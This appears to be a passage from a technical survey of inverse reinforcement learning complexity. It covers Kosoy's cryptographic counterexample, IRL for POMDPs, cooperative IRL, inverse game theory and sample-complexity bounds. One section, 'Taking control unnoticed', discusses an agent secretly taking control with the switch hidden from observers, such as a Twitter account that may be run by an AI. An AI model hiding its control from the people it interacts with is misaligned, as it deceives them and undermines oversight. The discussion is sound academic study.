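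The dot product for the unopened message $x$ is always $1-\alpha$, so a Student who could read $x$ would learn the secret from a single episode. The Student already has the encryption $y$ and the string $t$. Encrypting the message securely wouldn't by itself protect the secret, because a scheme can hide a message as a whole and still leak some of its bits. Using the dot product solves this problem, since Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that guessing the dot product of a hidden message with a random string noticeably better than chance is as hard as recovering the message.

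The records in this environment determine the reward, but computing it from them is infeasible. With potential shaping, by contrast, no amount of computing can tell two rewards apart. Because the keys are random, practically every run of this environment is hard, whereas NP-hardness concerns the worst case.

If the Student takes over for one episode and guesses $\alpha$, it averages 3/8, half of what the Teacher earns. A Student who had never watched the Teacher would average the same.

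The result depends on a secure public-key encryption scheme, a Student who only watches, and a polynomial limit on everyone's computation. Kosoy notes that a similar result would hold for an environment that takes a lot of computation to run if public-key encryption were impossible but one-way functions (easy to compute and hard to reverse) existed.

### What the Adversary is for

Without the fines, the Teacher would have many equally good ways to play and could use the choice to send a signal. For example, it could always open the first message when $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, and the second when $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 0$. The fines make randomness the only optimal choice. (For this to work, the rules must forbid the Adversary from sending a string $s$ of zeros. With $g = 0$, that guess is always right, and $r_2$ no longer depends on what the Teacher does.)

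The Adversary matters little if the Teacher is only pursuing its own reward, as IRL normally assumes. If the Teacher wants the Student to learn, the Adversary can penalize signalling but not prevent it. For example, the Teacher could pick $x_1$ so that the first bit of $y_1$ is $\alpha$. An Adversary that expected this would penalize the Teacher every time instead of half the time, so the signal would reduce the Teacher's expected reward by 1/2 for one episode. Kosoy accepts that a patient enough Teacher would still signal.

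### Is such an environment representative?

In the comments on Kosoy's post, one reader argued that it is unsurprising that a hostile environment can prevent learning, and that sacrificing one episode would give the Student perfect information. Kosoy replied that readers can ignore the Adversary at first and keep only $r_1$, and that hostile environments do not always prevent learning, since some online learning algorithms cope with them by acting randomly. Kosoy also objected to relying on signals, because people cannot formalise their preferences and so cannot communicate them to an AI, which is why we want to infer preferences from behaviour.

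Another commenter agreed that learning methods need guarantees in realistic environments, but thought this environment was too unlike the task of learning complicated, implicit preferences. They also thought computational complexity stops people in practice only when someone has deliberately made a problem hard, as in cryptography. For example, SAT solvers are useful even though SAT is NP-hard, and approximate solutions to the travelling salesman problem are good enough in practice.

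Kosoy challenged the critics to define a natural class of environments that excludes such constructions but is rich enough to contain other agents of similar complexity. Kosoy also denied that complexity is rarely an obstacle, arguing that a fast solver for arbitrary SAT instances would automate most engineering design and mathematical proof and solve protein folding. Impagliazzo and Levin had shown that if cryptography is possible, NP-complete problems are hard even on average for some almost uniform distributions of instances.

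Events since then support both sides. AI systems now predict protein structures and prove major theorems without a fast solver for arbitrary SAT instances, which supports the critic's view of typical problems. Kosoy's argument about approximation had appealed to the Unique Games Conjecture, then unproved, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard. OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture in October 2026, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse*. Two months earlier, Aaronson (2026), in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, had listed among an OpenAI model's results a proof that the Closest Vector Problem is hard to solve even within a polynomial factor of the best solution. The problem asks for the point of a many-dimensional lattice nearest to a given target. Neither result is about IRL. The approximation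 limits that apply to IRL come from set cover and maximum coverage, and they too concern the worst case.

Kosoy's last argument, about the burden of proof, was that the first counterexample found is usually the most hostile because it is the easiest to prove. Kosoy guessed that in a typical complex environment, IRL can extract some but not all of the important information about the reward. Nobody in the discussion offered a proof either way. Kosoy did prove that no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to learn from observation in every polynomial-time environment, so any guarantee has to restrict the environment or let the Student do more than watch.

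### Taking control unnoticed

A Student who plays the Teacher's part encrypts its own messages, so it knows both of them. Half the time, $\beta$ is 0 and both dot products equal $1-\alpha$, so two episodes are enough on average to find $\alpha$. If the Gamemaster knows who is playing, it can prevent this by setting $\beta = 1$ whenever the Student is in control. The dot products then always differ, and the Student can't tell which one equals $\alpha$.

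Kosoy therefore proposes letting the Student decide at random who is in control, with the choice hidden from the environment. The Student would switch between acting like a Teacher with $\alpha = 0$, acting like one with $\alpha = 1$, handing control to the real Teacher, and playing the best strategy it knows. The Student could then work out $\alpha$ by comparing how the environment responds in each case. No real environment is fully isolated from such a switch, but Kosoy suggests that some come close, such as a Twitter account that either a person or an AI might be running.

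*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies a related setting, in which an agent that knows neither the environment nor the reward can hand any decision to an advisor who knows both. Kosoy proves that if one of the agent's countably many hypotheses is true, the agent obtains nearly all the achievable value as its planning horizon grows. According to a reader's summary of the proof, an agent with horizon $t$ consults the advisor in about $t^{2/3}$ rounds, or around 10,000 in a million.

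The advisor may make mistakes, but they must become rarer or lose less reward as the horizon grows, an assumption Kosoy calls unrealistically strong. A sequel, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, adds that the earlier result also required the advisor's most probable action to be optimal. The proof also ignores all limits on computation. It shows that the agent gets enough information, which was not the difficulty in the encryption example. Whether a polynomial-time Student can do the same in general environments therefore remains open.

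### An expert who cannot see the state

The expert often lacks information too. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends an MDP with observations whose probabilities depend on the hidden state and the last action. The agent acts on its belief, a probability distribution over states that it updates after every observation.

In a standard example, a tiger waits behind one of two doors. The reward is 10 for opening the other door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening, which indicates the tiger's correct side with probability 0.85. After one growl from the left, opening the right-hand door is worth $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$ on average. After two growls from the left, the agent is 97% sure that the tiger is there, and opening the right-hand door is worth 6.7 on average.

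Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that the forward problem for POMDPs is PSPACE-hard, even when the horizon is no longer than the number of states. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take, and it includes all of NP. Checking a proposed reward is just as hard. The argument again gives the expert a choice between a guaranteed payoff and entering the POMDP. If the expert takes the payoff, the proposed reward fits only if no policy in the POMDP is worth more.

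Partial observability also rules out the imitation reward, though the zero reward still fits the expert's behavior. In the tiger problem, the expert first listens and later opens a door, while the tiger stays where it is. Since the best action changes but the state doesn't, no function of state and action can single out the expert's choice each time.

Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, assume that the observer has the expert's policy as a finite-state controller. This is a diagram in which each node prescribes an action and has one arrow to a next node for each possible observation. The expected reward from each pair of node and state then follows from a linear system, so it is linear in the unknown reward. Requiring the expert to do at least as well as a given alternative at a given belief therefore gives a linear inequality.

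But there are infinitely many alternatives and beliefs, so Choi and Kim keep only the beliefs that the expert reaches and a finite list of alternatives. They build this list in one of three ways. The first and most direct includes every policy that changes one node's action and arrows. The second adds one new node to the controller, with any action and any choice of arrows. Both lists grow exponentially with the number of observations, because each observation's arrow can lead to any node. The third uses the witness theorem from POMDP planning, which shows that it is enough to redirect one arrow at a time. If the expert uses every action somewhere, a controller with $N$ nodes and $Z$ observations then has at most $N^2Z$ alternatives.

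| Problem | Observations | Nodes | Changed policies | New nodes | Witness theorem | Time for the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 5 | 375 | 75 | 39 | 0.03 s |
| 5 by 5 grid | 9 | 2 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 1,044 | 1.5 s |
| Rock sampling | 2 | 16 | 32,768 | 2,048 | 634 | 3.8 s |
| Heaven or hell | 11 | 18 | $4.6 \times 10^{15}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ | 3,260 | 6.2 s |

A linear programme then picks a reward by margin and size, much as Ng and Russell's does. The method avoids the PSPACE-hard check by leaving most alternatives and beliefs out of the inequalities. The inequalities are therefore necessary but not sufficient, so a reward can satisfy all of them without making the expert optimal.

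In four of Choi and Kim's five test problems, planning with the recovered reward gave a policy as good as the expert's. In the rock-sampling problem, where a good rock is worth 10, the new policy scored 13.42 lower than the expert's under the true reward, although the two did equally well under the recovered reward. Choi and Kim also warn against judging a reward by its numerical distance from the true one. In the tiger problem, lowering the prize from 10 to 5.68 leaves the best policy unchanged, but raising the reward for listening from -1 to 3.05, a slightly smaller change, nearly halves the value of the resulting policy.

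If the observer has only the expert's actions and observations, it can reconstruct the expert's beliefs and adapt Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Each round of the algorithm then requires solving a POMDP, which Choi and Kim do approximately. The observer must also know what the expert saw and how the expert interpreted it. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) gives an algorithm for cases where the expert and the learner have different information. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) treats the agent as optimal for the POMDP it believes it faces, which may differ from the real one.

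### An expert who wants to be understood

All these experts act as if nobody were watching. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns the problem into a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the parameter $\theta$ that determines it. The task is to find the best pair of policies, so the robot learns the reward only as far as that helps the two of them earn it.

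A small example shows why the person should not behave like an ordinary expert. The person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over $\theta$ from 0 to 1. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an expert acting alone makes two staples. The robot infers a preference for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot can respond with 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint plan, the person makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92. Outside that range, 92 items of the better kind, including the person's two, are worth more than 51 of each, which are always worth 51.

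Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task, with 500 random rewards and a robot that learned by maximum-entropy IRL. The robot behaved significantly better after demonstrations chosen to be informative than after demonstrations that earned the most reward.

Finding the best joint plan for several agents who each see different things is NEXP-complete in general, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The cooperative game is easier because $\theta$ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game reduces to a POMDP for a single imaginary coordinator, with one hidden state for each combination of a world state and a value of $\theta$. The robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about $\theta$.

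The coordinator has a great many actions, however. It has to choose a rule that tells the person what to do for every possible $\theta$, as well as an action for the robot. If the person has $m_H$ actions, the robot $m_R$, and $\theta$ has $k$ possible values, there are $m_H^{\,k}\,m_R$ combinations. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove the exponential factor. A plan for the robot specifies its response to each thing the person might do. The person knows $\theta$ and can see the state, so for a given plan the program can calculate the value of each of the person's actions and take the best one, without listing any rules:

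$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a_H} \sum_{s'} T(s,a_H,a_R,s')\,\alpha_{v(a_H)}(s').$$

Here $s$ combines the world state with $\theta$, $T$ gives the transition probabilities, and $\alpha_\sigma(s)$ is the value of the plan $\sigma$. Under this plan, the robot takes $a_R$ now and follows the plan $v(a_H)$ after seeing the person take $a_H$. In the cooking example, the person and the robot can each add bread, meat, tomato or nothing. With ten possible recipes, the number of actions falls from about 4.2 million to 4, and the result is still exactly optimal. Replacing the maximum with a softmax average allows for a person who makes mistakes.

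This makes each step of planning take exponentially less computation, but the reduced problem is still a POMDP. If the human and the robot each have four actions, the robot has 4 plans for one step, 1,024 for two and about $4.4 \times 10^{12}$ for three, before the planning algorithm discards the inferior ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their reduction assumes one can program both players to follow a joint policy, which is impossible with people. Kosoy has a similar doubt about relying on signals, because the person would have to watch the AI and adjust the signals to it, which may be too much to ask of a fallible human operator.

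### Inferring what several players want

When the agents have different aims, their behaviour is an equilibrium of a game, and the observer looks for utilities (rewards) that explain it. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution $p$ and tells each player its own part, and no player gains by doing something else. For player $i$, with $a_{-i}$ standing for everyone else's actions, this means

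$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for all actions } a_i \text{ and } a_i'.$$

The inequalities are linear in the utilities, as in Ng and Russell's condition. But the sum has one term for every combination of the other players' actions, so the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of players.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, solve this for games where a few parameters determine the utilities. Suppose 30 drivers each choose between two roads, which gives about a billion combinations. Each driver cares only about which road they take and how many cars are on it, so 60 numbers are enough to describe a driver's utilities. If the drivers choose independently, the observer can compute the probability that a given number of others take a road by adding the drivers one at a time. These probabilities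 are the coefficients of the inequalities, and a small linear programme then finds utilities that satisfy them. The same approach runs in polynomial time for most compactly described games in the literature.

It also works for Nash equilibria, in which the players choose independently. Computing a Nash equilibrium from the utilities is intractable even for two players, so the inverse problem is easier here.

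As with a single agent, some of the utilities that fit are trivial. Kuleshov and Schrijvers require the parameters to sum to 1, but in some games constant utilities still satisfy this constraint. Choosing the non-negative parameters with the highest entropy, as they suggest, would select those constant utilities, because entropy is highest when all the parameters are equal. Maximising the margin in the inequalities, within fixed bounds, avoids this and is still a linear programme.

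The problem becomes NP-hard if the observer must also work out who affects whom. Kuleshov and Schrijvers translate 3SAT into a series of games, one for each clause. Each variable is a player who chooses *true* or *false*. In each game, the clause's three players choose the values that would satisfy it. One of them is linked to an extra player, but the observer doesn't know which one. A player's utilities are the same in every game, apart from the effect of the link, and its choice affects its utility only when it is linked. Picking the linked player therefore means picking which part of the clause is true. If the observer linked the same player in one game where it chose *true* and another where it chose *false*, no utilities could explain both choices, so a consistent set of links exists only if the 3SAT formula can be satisfied. Once the links are known, the utilities are easy to find.

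Later methods deal with imperfect data and larger games. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem as a contest between a program that proposes payoffs and one that searches for profitable deviations, and gives polynomial-time algorithms for both expected and sampled behaviour. *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach* (2025) selects the incenter, a central point of the set of fitting parameters, to make the answer robust to errors in the observed behaviour. However, the incenter is difficult to compute. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) allows players who are only approximately in equilibrium. Its guarantees cover convex games, and the problem may be intractable for other games. Both this paper and *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026), which applies inverse learning to traffic simulation,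 assume utilities that are linear in the unknown parameters.

Some randomness also helps in games where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the follower's utilities take less data to learn if its responses are smooth and slightly random instead of perfect.

An observer who can change the game can also learn the players' utilities by sending them signals and offering payments that depend on what they do. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) studies this for players who have not reached an equilibrium but learn from experience in a way that makes their average regret vanish over time. Once the observer has learned the utilities, it can use the same tools to steer the players towards outcomes it prefers.

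## Is finding the reward harder than learning to act?

The hardness proofs in the last two sections rely on restricted rewards, or on environments that are partly hidden or too large to list. A tabular MDP with an unrestricted reward has none of these features, so we can use it to compare the inverse and forward problems directly, first in computing time and then in data.

### One linear system or a long chain of steps

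Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's 1987 paper, which contains the hardness result for POMDPs, also proves that solving an ordinary MDP is P-complete. A fast parallel algorithm for a P-complete problem would give one for every problem in P, where "fast" means that a polynomial number of processors finish in time bounded by a power of the logarithm of the input length. Most researchers doubt that every problem in P has such an algorithm, so solving an MDP probably takes a long series of steps that must be done one after another. MDPs with deterministic transitions are an exception, and the same paper gives fast parallel algorithms for them.

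The inverse problem avoids this obstacle if the observer knows the expert's whole policy. The main step in checking a reward against an optimal expert, and in applying the anchor formula to a soft-optimal one, is solving a single linear system. László Csanky showed in 1976 that linear systems have fast parallel algorithms, so both tasks are easier to run in parallel than planning is. Selection rules that need a linear programme may not share this advantage, since linear programming in general is also P-complete.

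An observer with only recorded runs usually loses the advantage too. Abbeel and Ng's loop, maximum entropy and the Bayesian random walk all solve a forward problem in every round. In a tabular MDP with known transitions, the total time is still polynomial. The forward problems become much harder to solve when the learner has no transition table and must find good behaviour by trial and error.

### Starting from the expert's states

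Suppose an agent chooses left or right 20 times in a row, and every sequence of choices leads to a different place. There are about a million sequences, and the expert always goes left. Even if the current reward is high along the expert's path and low everywhere else, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm has to try every path to learn that the others are worse, as *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

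In 2023, Gokul Swamy and colleagues removed this search by starting the learner in states taken from the expert's demonstrations. In the example, the learner first tries both options at the last decision on the expert's path. It then starts one decision earlier, tries both options there, and follows what it has already learned for the rest of the run. Two trials for each of 20 decisions make 40 runs instead of a million. With $m$ actions and $H$ steps, the number of runs falls from $m^H$ to $mH$. The reduction is exponential because the demonstrations show which states a good policy visits, so the learner doesn't have to find them or examine the rest of the tree. Random transitions require more trials per decision, but the total stays polynomial. Swamy and colleagues also report large savings on simulated continuous control tasks.

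Their guarantee covers how well the learned policy performs compared with the expert, not how accurate the reward is. It also allows small mistakes to compound, because the learner has practised only in states that the expert visits. Suppose a task lasts 100 steps and gives a reward of 1 for each step on the expert's path. A learner that has a 1% chance per step of leaving the path, and cannot find its way back, collects about 63 on average instead of 100. If it could always return after one step, it would lose only about 1. In general, an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step can reduce the total reward over $H$ steps by an amount of order $\varepsilon H^2$ instead of $\varepsilon H$. *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors* (Espinosa Dice, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes avoiding compounding errors and avoiding worst-case exploration as seemingly contradictory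 aims, and notes that earlier methods had achieved only one of the two.

The method also needs a way to place the learner in a chosen state, which is easy in a simulator but often impractical with a real robot. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore proposes lowering the learner's value estimates for behaviour that departs from the expert's data. Lowering the reward for that behaviour is not enough, because the learner would still have to try it to discover that the reward is low.

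### Planning over a shorter horizon

Another way to save computation is to give the learner a smaller discount factor than the expert's, so that it plans less far ahead. Surprisingly, this can also improve the result. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain the improvement as protection against overfitting. Let $\gamma_0$ be the expert's discount factor, $\gamma$ the learner's, $N$ the number of observed state-action pairs and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. They bound the learned policy's loss, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by

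$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{n\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max},$$

where $\Pi_\gamma$ is the set of policies that some permitted reward makes optimal at $\gamma$. The term with the square root comes from estimating the reward with limited data, and it grows with $\gamma$. The other term is the cost of planning with the wrong discount factor, and it shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_0$. An intermediate value can therefore give the smallest total.

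The bound is too loose to predict the best $\gamma$. For $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma_0 = 0.99$, no policy can lose more than 100, but the term for using $\gamma = 0.9$ instead of $\gamma_0$ already adds 90 to the bound.

The argument about overfitting also depends on which rewards are permitted. Xu and colleagues prove that $\Pi_\gamma$ grows from a single policy at $\gamma = 0$ to nearly all policies as $\gamma$ approaches 1. It starts from a single policy only if the action with the highest immediate reward in each state is fixed in advance. If the reward can be any table, every policy is optimal for its own imitation reward at every discount factor, so $\Pi_\gamma$ always has $m^n$ members. For an unrestricted state-only reward, the fitting condition $P_E V \ge P_a V$ does not contain the discount factor, so $\Pi_\gamma$ is the same for every $\gamma$ above zero. In both cases a long horizon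 can still magnify estimation errors, through the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, but it does not add policies to $\Pi_\gamma$.

The experiments support the practical advice better than this explanation. Xu and colleagues tested Ng and Russell's linear programme and maximum entropy on four kinds of grid environment, with $\gamma_0 = 0.99$. They set aside a fifth of the expert's data, tried 20 random discount factors, and kept the one whose policy best matched the held-out actions. The chosen discount factor was below 0.99 for every amount of data, and its policy disagreed with the expert in fewer states than the policy learned at 0.99. It did about as well as a discount factor chosen using the expert's action in every state. With plenty of data, the linear programme did well even at very small discount factors, where it was matching the expert's actions one state at a time. The score counted matching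 actions in the original environment, so it doesn't show whether the shorter horizon gives a reward that works elsewhere.

Methods that plan by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation run faster with a lower discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.99, reducing the error by a factor of a million takes about 1,375 passes, over ten times as many as at 0.9. However, planning once at each of 20 random discount factors below 0.99 takes about 1,100 passes in total on average, so searching for a good discount factor uses up most of the saving.

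### Samples for a single reward

Bounds on the amount of data needed are hard to compare because they assume different kinds of access to the environment and different standards of success. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) studies an observer who knows an optimal expert's policy but has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples. The goal is to find one state-only reward that makes the expert's policy optimal under the true probabilities.

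They assume that some reward, scaled so that its absolute values sum to 1, satisfies every inequality in Ng and Russell's condition by a margin of at least $\beta$. Their programme looks for the smallest reward that satisfies all the estimated inequalities by a margin of 1. If the error in the coefficients of each inequality is at most $\beta/2$, this reward also satisfies the true inequalities. The number of samples they need is of order

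$$\frac{n^2}{\beta^2}\log(nm)$$

for a fixed discount factor and confidence level. Their full bound is also divided by $\alpha$, the smallest probability of reaching any given state in one step from the start. If a single random step decides which state the observer samples, $\alpha$ is at most $1/n$, which adds at least another factor of $n$.

The bound's constants are also large. In the two-state example, $\beta = 1$ when the expert switches out of A and stays in B. With $\alpha = 1/2$ and 95% confidence, the bound is about 27,000 samples, but an observer who knew the transitions were deterministic could learn them by seeing each action once in each state. The bound is useful for showing how the number of samples grows, but not for estimating how much data to collect.

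The dependence on $\beta$ reflects a real difficulty. Suppose the expert's action leads to state C with probability 0.51 and to D with probability 0.49, and the alternative leads to each with probability 0.5. If the reward depends only on the state, the expert's choice implies that C is at least as good as D. An observer who estimates the expert's probability of reaching C as 0.49 would conclude the opposite. Telling 0.51 from 0.5 with reasonable confidence takes about 10,000 observations, and the number of observations needed grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero.

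*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) uses a similar example to show that an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities can shift the set of state-only rewards that fit the expert's behavior by a fixed distance. The same can happen if the reward must stay constant over time, or must make the expert's action better by a fixed margin. It can't happen if the reward is an unrestricted table for each time step, because small changes to the reward can then offset small errors in the probabilities. Restricting the reward reduces ambiguity, but can make the result much more sensitive to errors in the data.

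### The price of finding every reward

For free reward tables, Metelli and colleagues ask how much data it takes to estimate the whole feasible set. The expert acts for $H$ steps, and rewards lie between −1 and 1 and may change at every step. The observer has a simulator, which returns a random next state for any chosen state, action and step. An estimate is accurate if every reward in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs by at most $\epsilon$ in each entry, and vice versa. To achieve this with probability $1-\delta$, any algorithm needs, in the worst case, a number of queries of order at least

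$$\frac{H^3nm}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac1\delta + n\Big).$$

Querying every state, action and step equally often achieves the same rate up to logarithmic factors. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, $H^3$ becomes $H^2$ in both results.

The lower bound and the guarantee for uniform sampling can be far apart even when they grow at the same rate. For 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the lower bound is about 7 million queries, while the guarantee requires about 3 trillion.

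The $n$ inside the bracket makes the total grow with the square of the number of states. It comes from the free value function in the explicit description of the feasible set. For each state and action, the observer averages the next state's value $V$ using estimated probabilities. Suppose an action leads to each of 1,000 states with equal probability, and the observer has 10,000 samples of it. For one fixed $V$ with entries between −1 and 1, the error in the average is typically at most about 0.01. But the feasible set contains rewards built from every possible $V$, including one that is 1 wherever the estimated probability is too high and −1 wherever it is too low. For that $V$, the errors add up to about 0.25 instead of partly cancelling. Reducing this to 0.01 would take over 600 times as many samples. In general, the number of samples needed for each state and action to keep the error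 small for every $V$ at once is proportional to $n$.

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) shows that an observer testing only a few given rewards avoids the extra $n$. The observer has no simulator and must reach each state by acting, so the sample count is in whole exploratory runs instead of single queries. For a few rewards, the number of runs is of order $(H^3nm/\epsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$, the same as for learning to act well under a known reward. If the observer must be ready to test any bounded reward, the bound again includes the bracket with the extra $n$.

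The same extra factor appears in reward-free exploration, a forward problem in which an agent explores before it learns which reward to maximise. Lazzati and colleagues prove that this takes as many runs in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, as preparing to test any reward against the expert. IRL is therefore no harder than the corresponding forward problem in the amount of exploration it needs, though the observer also needs runs of the expert.

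### Only recorded runs

Many observers can neither use a simulator nor explore, so they have to learn from recorded runs. For this setting, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, give an algorithm that needs a polynomial amount of data and time. They estimate the formula that turns a value function and a table of penalties into a reward, rather than estimating a set of rewards. They measure the error only over states that a chosen evaluation policy visits, so mistakes in unreachable states don't count.

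The algorithm puts the observed frequencies into the formula and then subtracts a safety margin from every entry, with a larger margin where data are scarce. With high probability, no estimated reward is higher than the true one built from the same values and penalties. This prevents a planner from being drawn to actions that look good only because of a statistical error. The number of runs is of order

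$$\frac{H^4\,n\,C^\star\log\mathcal N}{\epsilon^2}$$

for small $\epsilon$. Here $C^\star$ measures how poorly the recorded behaviour covers what the evaluation policy does, and equals 1 when both are the expert's own behaviour. The factor $\log\mathcal N$ measures the variety of value functions under consideration. It is about $n$ if any value function is possible, and can be much smaller if they all belong to a simple family. Apart from this factor, the rate resembles the one for learning to act from recorded runs, and on that basis Zhao and colleagues call IRL "no harder than standard RL" in this setting.

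When the learner can also explore, it first collects suitable data and then runs the same algorithm. This takes about $H^4nm\log\mathcal N/\epsilon^2$ runs, but the theorem covers only errors below $H^{-9}(nm)^{-6}$. For 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that is about $2 \times 10^{-19}$, so the result shows that the number of runs grows polynomially but gives little indication of how much data is needed in practice. The lower bounds match the guarantees up to powers of $H$ and logarithms when there are at least as many actions as states. With fewer actions, they also differ by a factor of about $n/m$.

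Recorded runs may also leave part of the environment completely unknown. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) require the expert to be optimal only from the starting states, so its behaviour in states it never reaches doesn't matter. The data still don't show where untried actions would have led, so they replace the feasible set with two sets that the data can determine. The inner set contains the rewards that fit wherever the untried actions lead, and the outer set contains those that fit for at least one possibility. The true feasible set lies between them.

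Suppose the records from the two-state example show only an expert who switches out of A and then stays in B. Let staying in B earn 1, staying in A earn $x$, and both switches earn 0. The expert's plan is worth 1 from A. The observer has never seen anyone stay in A, so does not know where that action leads. If it led to B, taking it would be worth $x + 1$, so only rewards with $x \le 0$ fit wherever the action might lead. In fact the action leaves the agent in A, and staying there forever is worth $2x$, so the reward fits whenever $x \le 1/2$. Rewards with $0 < x \le 1/2$ therefore belong to the outer set but not to the inner one. More records of the same behaviour would not show whether these rewards fit, because the expert never stays in A.

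Neither set can be listed reward by reward, but a program can test any proposed reward in about $Hn^2m$ operations. It works backwards from the last time step, computing the highest and lowest values each alternative action could have under transitions consistent with the data. The reward is in the inner set if the expert's actions are at least as good as the highest values, and in the outer set if they are at least as good as the lowest.

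If separate exploratory runs supply the transition data, the number of expert runs needed depends on how rare the expert's rarest states are, not on $\epsilon$. To have a 95% chance of seeing a state that appears in 1% of runs, the observer needs about 300 runs. The number of exploratory runs does depend on $\epsilon$, and it again includes an extra factor for the number of states, here counting only those the exploration reaches. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities can put a reward in the wrong set, so Lazzati and colleagues also give a cautious version of the test that allows for a margin of error in every probability. With high probability, every reward in its inner set makes the expert exactly optimal, even when data are limited, but the method needs more data to locate the two sets accurately.

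### Large state spaces with linear structure

All these bounds grow with the number of states, so they are of little use when $n$ is in the billions. A common remedy in forward reinforcement learning is to assume a linear MDP, in which $d$ known features of each state and action determine both the reward and the transitions:

$$r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\theta, \qquad p(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\mu(s').$$

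The vector $\theta$ and the function $\mu$ are unknown. This assumes much more than a linear reward, which places no restriction on the transitions.

Lazzati and colleagues prove in their work on scaling that this structure does not make the feasible set easy to learn. The observer still needs a number of expert samples proportional to $n$, even if the expert is deterministic and the observer can query it at any state. The expert's action at a single unqueried state can change which rewards fit exactly. If the observer knows the expert's policy, the dependence on $n$ disappears.

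They therefore drop the requirement of an exact fit and measure the expert's shortfall under a proposed reward, which is the best attainable value minus the expert's value. In their example, an expert likes muffins slightly more than cake and hates vegetable soup, with true rewards of 1, 0.99 and −1. A reward that swaps the values of muffins and cake doesn't fit exactly, but its shortfall is only 0.01. A reward of 1 for soup and −1 for the other two has a shortfall of 2. However, a reward of 0.99 for muffins, −1 for cake and 1 for soup also has a shortfall of only 0.01, even though it ranks soup far above cake. The expert only eats muffins, so its behaviour doesn't show how cake and soup compare.

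Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment without using the expert's data. Then, for each proposed reward, it uses the exploratory runs to estimate the best attainable value and the demonstrations to estimate the expert's value. It accepts the reward if the expert's estimated shortfall is below a chosen threshold. With high probability, a threshold of $\epsilon$ accepts every reward that fits exactly and no reward whose true shortfall is more than $2\epsilon$. The table gives how many runs are enough, leaving out logarithms and the dependence on $\delta$.

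| Setting | Expert runs | Exploratory runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular, a few candidate rewards | $H^3nm/\epsilon^2$ | $H^3nm/\epsilon^2$ |
| Tabular, any bounded reward | $H^3nm/\epsilon^2$ | $H^3n^2m/\epsilon^2$ |
| Tabular, any linear reward with $d$ features | $H^3d/\epsilon^2$ | $H^3n^2m/\epsilon^2$ |
| Linear MDP with $d$ features | $H^3d/\epsilon^2$ | $H^5d^2/\epsilon^2$ |

A linear reward is enough to remove $n$ from the number of expert runs, because the observer only has to estimate the expert's feature expectations. Removing $n$ from the number of exploratory runs also requires linear transitions. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is too strong for many real applications, and they did not test their algorithm, CATY-IRL, in experiments. CATY-IRL tests candidate rewards but doesn't propose them, so the observer still needs some way to find good ones. Each test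 also requires solving a forward problem approximately.

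## Do the efficient answers survive a wrong model of the expert?

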